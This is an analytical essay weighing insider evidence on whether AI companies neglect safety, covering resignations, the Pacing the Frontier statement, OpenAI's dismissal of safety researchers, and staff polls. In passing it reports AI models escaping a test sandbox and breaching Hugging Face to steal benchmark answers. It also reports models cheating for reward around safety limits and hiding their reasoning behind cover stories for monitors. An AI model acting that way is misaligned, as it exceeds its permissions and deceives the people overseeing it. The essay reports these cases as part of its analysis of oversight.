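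The theory that the warnings are marketing fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic equity and denied that they were a "marketing stunt". It also doesn't fit Hubinger well, because an advertisement might boast of dangerous power but would hardly add that the company has no plan for controlling it. If executives would talk about catastrophe whether or not they believed in it, their warnings are almost no evidence that they do.

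Some skeptics also pointed to signs of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. Such preparation fits poorly with Coxon's remark to ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response", but a planned announcement can still be accurate.

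In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That didn't happen. The story is second-hand and concerns one person, but it is a useful warning about forecasts such as Coxon's, because access to unreleased models helps people describe what the models can do now much more than it helps them predict when control will fail.

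### Robinson and the limits of trial and error

David Robinson had seen more safety work than Coxon. He left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an October 3 essay in The Atlantic. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he led transparency work on the safety team. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) calls him "safety systems lead", which overstates his rank.

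Robinson wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint as being about OpenAI's culture of sprinting from launch to launch, which leaves too little room for care. He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He cited an incident in which OpenAI's own AI breached the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

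The argument can hold even if the company is getting better at safety. Suppose lessons from each generation of models halve the frequency of failures in the next, but greater capability makes each failure three times as harmful. Expected harm still rises by 50% per generation. Trial and error works well as long as errors are minor and reversible, but eventually one may be severe and irreversible.

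Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the rigor of a nuclear power plant. He thought the problem went deeper than any particular rule or law, so he mainly proposed changing how people at the companies work. Nuclear operators have to show a regulator that a reactor can withstand foreseeable accidents before they start it up, rather than learning from the accidents. An AI company would find this hard to copy, because engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how advanced models fail. A company that took the nuclear standard literally might have to delay launches until it had an established way to validate its risk decisions before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established way exists yet. Robinson's complaint therefore combines the neglect claim with the pace claim.

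Robinson's complaint is worth more than a general warning because he knew how OpenAI produced its safety reports and was in effect criticizing a system he had helped to build. He also praised his former colleagues, who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", so the complaint doesn't read like a grudge. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him one of the "most principled, and most pragmatic" people he knew. This is evidence that Robinson means what he wrote, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI's launch schedule is too tight. Records of when each safety test began and ended, and how often a result delayed a launch, would be much better evidence on that point.

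OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both OpenAI and Robinson could be right, since safeguards can improve every year and still fall further behind the systems they are meant to contain. Bot Mutiny adds that TechCrunch had reported no connection between his resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shortly before.

One unimpressed reader quoted by 凤凰网 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help, but wealth better explains when people complain than what they say. A rich person can afford the financial risk of speaking, and so of telling the truth. If Robinson still holds OpenAI stock, his essay could only have lowered its value.

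### Other departures in 2026

In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". *The Safety Exodus* reports that he meant several interconnected crises, not just AI. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes his complaint that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and notes that he named no specific incidents. Nobody outside the company can therefore check the complaint, which would probably apply to most employers.

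Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI two days after Sharma's announcement and gave her reasons in the New York Times. She had worked on pricing and early safety policies, and she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Her objection concerns how a company makes money from its users and has little to do with loss of control, though reports often group the two departures together.

| Who left | Job | Month | Safety work? | Main complaint |
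|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | February | Yes | Pressure to set values aside |
| Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February | In part | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | September | No | Race to superintelligence |
| Robinson | Led transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | October | Yes | Too little care between launches |

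In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving" and listed Leike, Miles Brundage and Andrea Vallone as earlier departures. They held different posts, ranging from research on superhuman AI to research on users' mental health, so the list does not show repeated turnover in a single job. A departure such as Heidecke's counts as turnover, but it is testimony only if the person leaving states a complaint.

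### The missing denominator

The table lists four people, but nobody has published the total they should be compared with. To judge whether four is a lot, one would need to know how many people did safety work at each company, how many of them left, how many left without commenting publicly, and how many of those who stayed were content.

An example with invented numbers shows why size matters. Suppose that each year 0.5% of a careful company's staff would resign and publicly call it reckless, and that 2% would do so at a company that really was reckless. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is:

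| Staff who could speak | Careful company | Reckless company | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% | 1.01 |

Among 1,000 people, at least one accuser is almost certain to appear whether the company is careful or reckless, so a single accuser should not change anyone's mind. The total would still be informative, because the careful company would produce about five accusers a year and the reckless one about 20. Coxon should be counted as one of a large group, since he was not on a safety team and any researcher at either company could have written his thread. Robinson came from a smaller group, so his resignation is probably more informative than Coxon's.

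In 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that departures had cut the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to about 16. Losing nearly half of a group within months is a lot by most standards. The article named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. But the count was a former employee's estimate, covered only one kind of safety work, and did not separate people who left in protest from people who left for a better offer. No comparable count for 2026 seems to be public for Anthropic or OpenAI.

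Silence is hard to interpret. Some people leave quietly because they have no complaint, and others because they fear for their equity or their next job. Staying does not prove that someone is content, either. Hubinger and Marks stayed, and Marks wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". A safety researcher who thinks the company gets the balance about right has little reason to say so publicly, and newspapers would not report it. Anthropic and OpenAI could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing the size of their safety teams, how many people leave those teams each year compared with other teams, and the results of anonymous staff surveys.

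## The Pacing the Frontier statement by employees

Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic, along with more than a thousand other employees of AI companies. Hubinger and Leike, who now works at Anthropic, also signed. The statement appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

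### The argument and the request

The signers' argument takes up six sentences and has five steps:

1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors.
2. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.
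3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
4. Each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.
5. The world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

The signers then make a single request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop" those tools.

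The statement doesn't describe the tools. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Some suggested a deal like nuclear arms control agreements. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" on what pacing means.

The argument works even for someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary. Suppose developing the tools costs $1 billion and there is a 1% chance of needing them to prevent $1 trillion of harm. The expected benefit is $10 billion, ten times the cost. Someone who puts the chance at 50% has the same reason to sign, so a signature doesn't show how worried the signer is. Several signers were troubled by the risk that tools for slowing AI could give whoever holds them a great deal of power, which this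 calculation leaves out.

### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, saved a copy of the list on the first day, also under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Anthropic's employees made up 47% of the total (533), followed by OpenAI's (330), Google's (191) and Meta's (62). By July 29 the total had passed 1,200, as Nolan reported. A day later it was 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

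The best-known signers run research at competing companies. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and the startup Thinking Machines (John Schulman), and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also signed. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is among the first twenty names on the list.

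Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, and they are much higher than other published figures. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart last updated in May 2026, puts that company's headcount at about 3,000. Tetley (2026) relayed a report in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

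| Company | Signers | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | About 3,000 (Palazzolo, May) | 18% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | About 4,500 (Tetley, March) | 7.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, July) | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's July headcount for OpenAI is well above the company's target for December, so it probably includes people who don't work there, such as former staff who never updated their profiles. The older headcounts are too low for July because OpenAI, at least, was hiring fast. The true shares are probably in between.

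The 199 Google signers come from across the company, including its hardware and cloud businesses, but the headcount is for DeepMind alone, so the share of DeepMind's staff who signed must be lower than 1.9%. Trask also counted signers by searching the page for company names, which counts anyone listed under "Google DeepMind, Google" twice.

### Why a signature rate is not a survey result

By Trask's figures, about 4% of staff across the three companies signed. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, because they include people who agreed but avoid petitions, people who were afraid to sign and people who hadn't heard about it yet, as well as opponents. A petition records only agreement, while the AI Impacts survey also let researchers answer "less" or "about the same".

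The share of employees who sign the statement is the share who agree with it multiplied by the share of those who get around to signing. A 10% signing rate at Anthropic could mean that everyone there agreed and one in ten signed, or that one in ten agreed and all of them signed. If the signers meant what they signed, the signing rate is only a minimum for the share who agree.

Comparing signing rates between companies is also unreliable. Anthropic's rate was two or three times OpenAI's, but Anthropic's chief executive had signed and Altman apparently had not. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees (90%) signed a letter demanding his return. That question affected their own jobs and shares, so the rate for a letter about international governance was bound to be lower, however strongly people felt.

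The signers are also more senior than the staff as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on the upper ranks, and he notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The list is therefore better evidence of what research leaders think than of what employees think. Not all the signers are researchers, though. They include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) describes the list as a statement by more than 1,000 "AI researchers" endorsing a coordinated slowdown, which misstates both who signed and what they endorsed.

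### What the signers did and didn't assert

Other journalists made the second mistake too. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, has the error in its headline, as does WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). The signers asked for the means to slow down, in case that turns out to be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

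The statement supports a conditional form of the pace claim, that AI development could soon outpace safety work. It does not support the spending claim or the neglect claim, because the signers did not claim that safety research is short of money or that any company had skipped a test. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers split almost evenly between wanting faster and slower progress, and people on either side could have signed the statement.

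The signers were much firmer about competition. In theory, a company does too little for safety partly because it gains by arriving first, and here people who help to set the pace reported that pressure from experience. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard example from game theory to describe the problem. Suppose one company's payoffs, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

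| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

A company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same payoffs, both companies race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

But the payoff for racing alone might be 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the company's executives see little value in winning with a system they can't control. The company would then prefer to slow down if it could be sure its rival was doing the same, which economists call an assurance game. The signers' words are consistent with either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in an assurance game only need a way to verify that their rivals have slowed, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each company would cheat if it could, so somebody has to punish cheating.

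Signers differed on what kind of coordination problem they faced. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once everyone knows that everyone else wants to slow down, which describes an assurance game. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted any arrangement to be "enforceable" so that countries that stayed out would gain no advantage.

Companies seem to have some room to act alone despite competitive pressure. OpenAI paused some of its own model development after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for its rivals. This doesn't refute the signers, because a short pause to fix a known fault sets a company back much less than a long one to let safety research catch up. Mowshowitz argues that the companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment even by the standard of their own interests. If he is right, competition can't fully explain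 the underinvestment, because a company would gain by spending more on safety whatever its rivals did.

### How far the signers' reasons differ

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers (6%) left a public comment in a personal capacity. Because they are a small, self-selected group, their comments show the range of views among signers but not how common each one was.

Signers differed on how soon a slowdown might be needed, if at all. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at the same company, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure"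 that might never be necessary, but said nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

The signers also disagreed about how likely things are to go wrong. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security capabilities of the most advanced models, but worried that much more ordinary ones could attack hospitals.

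Others had concerns about the remedy. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he feared regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, and hoped that starting early would produce better proposals. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, citing jobs, democratic institutions and the environment among her reasons.

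A few signers' comments make claims about safety effort that the statement itself does not. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to push AI companies "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that safety gets only momentary attention before everyone returns to the race. She said slowing down should mean redirecting more of the industry's capabilities toward safety research, not slowing the pace of research. These comments don't establish what the other thousand signers think, and neither Wolverton nor Atwood quantified the shortfall in safety work.

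### When the boss signs too

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, although employees usually write open letters to put pressure on their employers. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, and had much less to fear than the serving OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously two years earlier. This probably explains a good part of why the new statement drew more than 1,300 signatures, compared with 13 for the earlier letter.

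Approval from company leaders also makes each signature weaker evidence of private conviction, because some people may have signed to please a manager or to avoid being the only one on their team who hadn't. Signatures from Google and Meta may be stronger evidence, because staff there had less assurance that the company approved. When CNN asked for a response, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The most senior researchers were fairly safe signing at any company. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and unusual freedom to speak. Still, nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names, so leaders' approval did not remove every reason for caution.

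Executives had their own interests in signing, including restraining competitors. If every company slows by the same amount, the leaders keep their lead. But a rule that applied only to the most advanced systems would let everyone else catch up, so a leading company can't be sure that a slowdown would benefit it.

The statement's timing is another reason for suspicion. Eight weeks earlier, on June 1, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. OpenAI was preparing to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. A reputation for responsibility is part of what Anthropic offers investors. The company tells them in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

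Signing also moved responsibility to the government without committing the signers' companies to anything. If the government did nothing, executives could point out that they had asked it to act. Schulman pointed to an alternative, saying he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

The executives may also have meant what they signed. Someone who believes that AI research could run out of control, and that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, would want rules that bind everybody. Wanting to restrain competitors is not a sign of bad faith, because it follows from the problem the statement describes. The rules would also bind the signers' own companies, in an industry whose value depends on fast progress. There may also be a legal reason to turn to the government. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at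 Google, noted that antitrust rules hamper coordination between companies.

The executives' other statements fit this reading fairly well. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, before the Hugging Face breach made such views popular. In September, Pachocki went beyond the statement, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. If the warnings were meant to impress investors, they should have been most prominent there. But Anthropic's calmer tone when it was asking for money also weakens the case that the warnings were sincere.

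A chief executive could help distinguish the two readings by publishing the terms on which the company would slow down, such as which rivals must join and what inspectors may see. A sincere company would lose little by making this offer, since it would have to act only if the others did, but a company that wanted only the credit would risk having to keep its word. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as going part of the way toward such an offer, because the company accepts evaluators embedded in its operations but treats the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do together. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, which the signers wanted to be able to slow.

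### The answers

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signers were "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He still called the statement progress. Mowshowitz shared many of Soares's objections but thought that blunter wording would have lost a lot of signers. He also relayed Tim Fist's point that the signers neither specified what an intervention would look like nor supplied evidence that would convince lawmakers.

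The request depends on foreign cooperation, and the early signs were poor. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". But *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

American politicians disagreed in their responses. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had asked the government to support much of what these lawmakers wanted the companies to do themselves.

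Trump responded on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay. Romoser and colleagues quote him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that those raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen". Garekar (2026) adds in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was divided and inactive.

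The administration acted later that month, but not on the request. On September 29, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside reviewers could catch neglect at a single company, and their methods might one day help verify a slowdown, but reviews would not relieve the pressure on companies to race.

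The government's own capacity to judge AI systems also came into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the federal center for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Rival companies and foreign governments will trust American tools for verifying a slowdown only if they believe the people running them are independent. As of early December, the US government does not appear to have started the international effort the signers requested.

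## Dismissals, silence and anonymous accounts

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 mostly had their leaders' approval. Two months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while Balesni says the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Whoever is right, the dismissals may have discouraged other employees from speaking out, which would limit what can be learned from insider testimony.

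### The dispute over the dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang, a program manager, had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed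 reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations they knew of, including some they had heard only as rumors. Korbak and Wang also posted the reasons they say OpenAI gave them.

| Accusation | Source of the accusation | Their answer | Records that could help settle it |
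|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | OpenAI told him so orally, he says | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies | His messages and the policy in force on each date |
| Wang accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her this reason, she says | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Access logs, IT requests, her report to the executive |
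| Balesni shared sensitive material with outsiders | Implied by OpenAI's general statement | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and kept board members and executives involved | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |
| They leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site | Rumor | They did not, and the article undermined their own work | Possibly none outside the news site |
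| They shared a board-level memo | Rumor | OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption | Records of who opened and sent the memo |

OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to the CBS News story *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

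Korbak says OpenAI fired him over the way he communicated with METR, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. OpenAI gave Korbak the reason orally, so there may be no written record of it.

On other points, both sides could be right. The three wrote that they don't "believe" they went outside the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to act within OpenAI's policies. Neither statement rules out that they broke a written rule. An employee can follow a team's normal practice and still violate the written policy, especially when the company is revising it during an emergency. If that happened here, the most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated people outside the safety team who did the same thing.

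The denials are weak evidence, because dismissed employees would usually deny misconduct whether or not they had committed it, and a company would defend the dismissals either way. The three did not choose to lose their jobs, so the loss doesn't make their complaint more credible in the way that Kokotajlo's expected sacrifice did in 2024. The details in their letter are stronger evidence. For instance, OpenAI holds the logs and could contradict Wang's account of the email, so inventing it would have been risky. OpenAI may have ordinary reasons for saying little, such as the employees' privacy or the sensitivity of the information.

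None of these records would settle Balesni's claim about OpenAI's motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes a partly similar case from before the 2024 departures, the dismissal of Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team. A company could use leaking as a pretext for dismissing troublesome safety staff. But safety researchers work with outsiders more than most of their colleagues do, which gives them more chances to break confidentiality rules. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many other employees OpenAI had dismissed for leaks.

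### What the three asked for, and what they praised

Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR.
2. It should preserve "monitorability", the ability of people to catch dangerous behavior by reading the reasoning that a model writes out. While OpenAI relies on this for safety, it should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
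3. It should let safety staff talk openly with one another and with outside experts, and state clearly how they may do so.

The second recommendation could require the biggest sacrifice from OpenAI, which might have to delay or give up a more capable design. The three were asking for delay as a form of safety effort, but they did not estimate how much would be enough. They also gave no figures for the safety team's money, staff or computing power.

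Their letter is poor evidence of long neglect at OpenAI. They wrote that staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", that the company had encouraged them to consult independent experts, and that this had been normal until the week of the dismissals. They counted OpenAI's collaboration with auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. People with a grievance have reason to describe their former employer harshly, so this praise deserves some weight. They may also have included it to make the dismissals look like a break with a culture that the letter's recipients would want to restore.

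The praise fits poorly with Kokotajlo's account of a "chilling effect" on research into AGI risks, although he had left before Wang returned to the company in 2025. It fits better with Robinson's essay, published five days before the letter, because a company can let its staff object freely and still rush its launches. Wang sounded less forgiving in her own post, which Forlini quotes: "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances."

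### How fear distorts the record

Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. This account is secondhand, since Korbak and colleagues no longer work there. But the dismissals could plausibly have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, because employees who don't know which acts led to the dismissals will avoid many that wouldn't get them fired.

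Dismissal is the most visible risk for critics, but counting dismissals would miss people with other concerns about speaking up. The 2024 exit agreements threatened people's equity, and critics may also worry about finding another job. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using an official channel. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask what the procedures were.

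It may seem obvious that fear makes the public record too reassuring. But fear changes who speaks as well as how many, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees:

| Opinion of the company's safety work | Staff | Speak publicly if they feel safe | Speak publicly if they are afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very alarmed | 200 | 20 | 8 |
| Mildly worried | 400 | 20 | 2 |
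| Content | 400 | 4 | 4 |

Fear reduces the number of critics from 40 to 10, so a reader who judges the problem by counting critics will underestimate it. Fear also raises the share of critics who are very alarmed from 50% to 80%. Only a third of all worried employees are very alarmed, so a reader who assumes the critics are typical of them will overestimate their alarm.

How much fear silences people probably also depends on the claim. Coxon could say, without revealing a secret, that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. An employee who reports that the company skipped a particular test on a particular day may breach a confidentiality agreement, and may be one of only a few people who could have known. Fear should therefore suppress evidence of neglect more than it suppresses general warnings about pace. For example, the complaint about Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 circulated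 for almost two years before Campbell confirmed it under oath.

The record probably understates insiders' concern that safety is neglected. It is much less clear which way the record is skewed on the pace of AI development. By the autumn of 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI had both called for caution, so an employee risked little by agreeing with them. The people missing from that debate may instead be those who think the current pace is fine.

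Some researchers also risk less than others by speaking out. International Business Times, relaying an Axios report from October, describes sought-after researchers who publicly criticize their employers' decisions and push executives toward stronger safety measures. Some have favorable vesting arrangements, which would weaken any threat to their equity. A program manager or recruiter usually has less bargaining power. The public record therefore overrepresents sought-after researchers, who may know more about unreleased models but may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

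### The poll in which 82% had kept quiet

A poll should measure silence better than a count of critics. In October 2026, Movchan Agency published a poll on its blog with the headline finding that 82% of the people building AI had stayed silent about safety concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) gives the fuller wording, which covers a concern about "safety, capability, or accuracy" that someone held back in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky.

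The headline mentions only safety, but the 82% figure combines concerns about safety, accuracy and capability. An accuracy concern could be that a chatbot gives customers the wrong refund policy. A capability concern could be that the product does less than the company claims, which nearly a quarter of respondents believed. The 82% could therefore include no one who kept quiet about safety. If silence about each kind of concern were equally common and independent of silence about the others, a total of 82% would mean that about 44% kept quiet about each.

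The 82% includes anyone who kept quiet about a concern in even one meeting. Since 54% said it had happened more than once, 28% had apparently kept quiet only once. The 82% would include somebody who raised twenty concerns and kept quiet about one, and somebody who said nothing in the meeting but emailed the manager afterwards. A better question would cover only safety concerns from the past year, and would also ask how many the person had raised and what happened to them.

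Who the respondents were matters even more. An "AI worker" could be a researcher at a frontier AI company or a developer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website, and only the researcher could say much about whether OpenAI or Anthropic neglects safety. Before relying on the 82%, a reader would need to know how the agency found people, how many it invited, how many answered, whether the invitation mentioned safety or silence, and whether the agency checked where respondents worked.

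Mousicos also reports that 72% of the poll's respondents would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% of researchers wanted slower progress. The difference could be due to three years of events and a different question, or to a sample of unusually worried people, which is why it matters how the poll recruited its respondents.

When the agency asked respondents why they had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting. These reasons are plausible and consistent with what individual insiders have said, but they don't show how common such fears are at frontier AI companies unless the sample came from those companies.

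AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, has designed a survey that addresses some of these problems. Only employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take it. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. The questions cover what employees know about concerns that could be raised, what keeps them from speaking up and how companies evaluate employees' reports. To exclude impostors, AIWI controls where people enter the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer and removes contradictory responses.

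It is difficult to check respondents' identities without collecting them. AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but means no one can reliably calculate a rate for each company. Participation is voluntary, so people with a bad experience may be overrepresented, and those most afraid may stay away. No results appear to be public yet.

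Companies could make this kind of research much easier or harder. AIWI told Transformer, for the article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

Reporters can reach frightened employees without a survey by promising them anonymity. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates", who told Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. The sources said researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Some insiders think one is possible, and others want the companies to stop training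 new models entirely.

The sources described two technical problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating to collect the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. That would weaken the safeguard that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had asked OpenAI to preserve.

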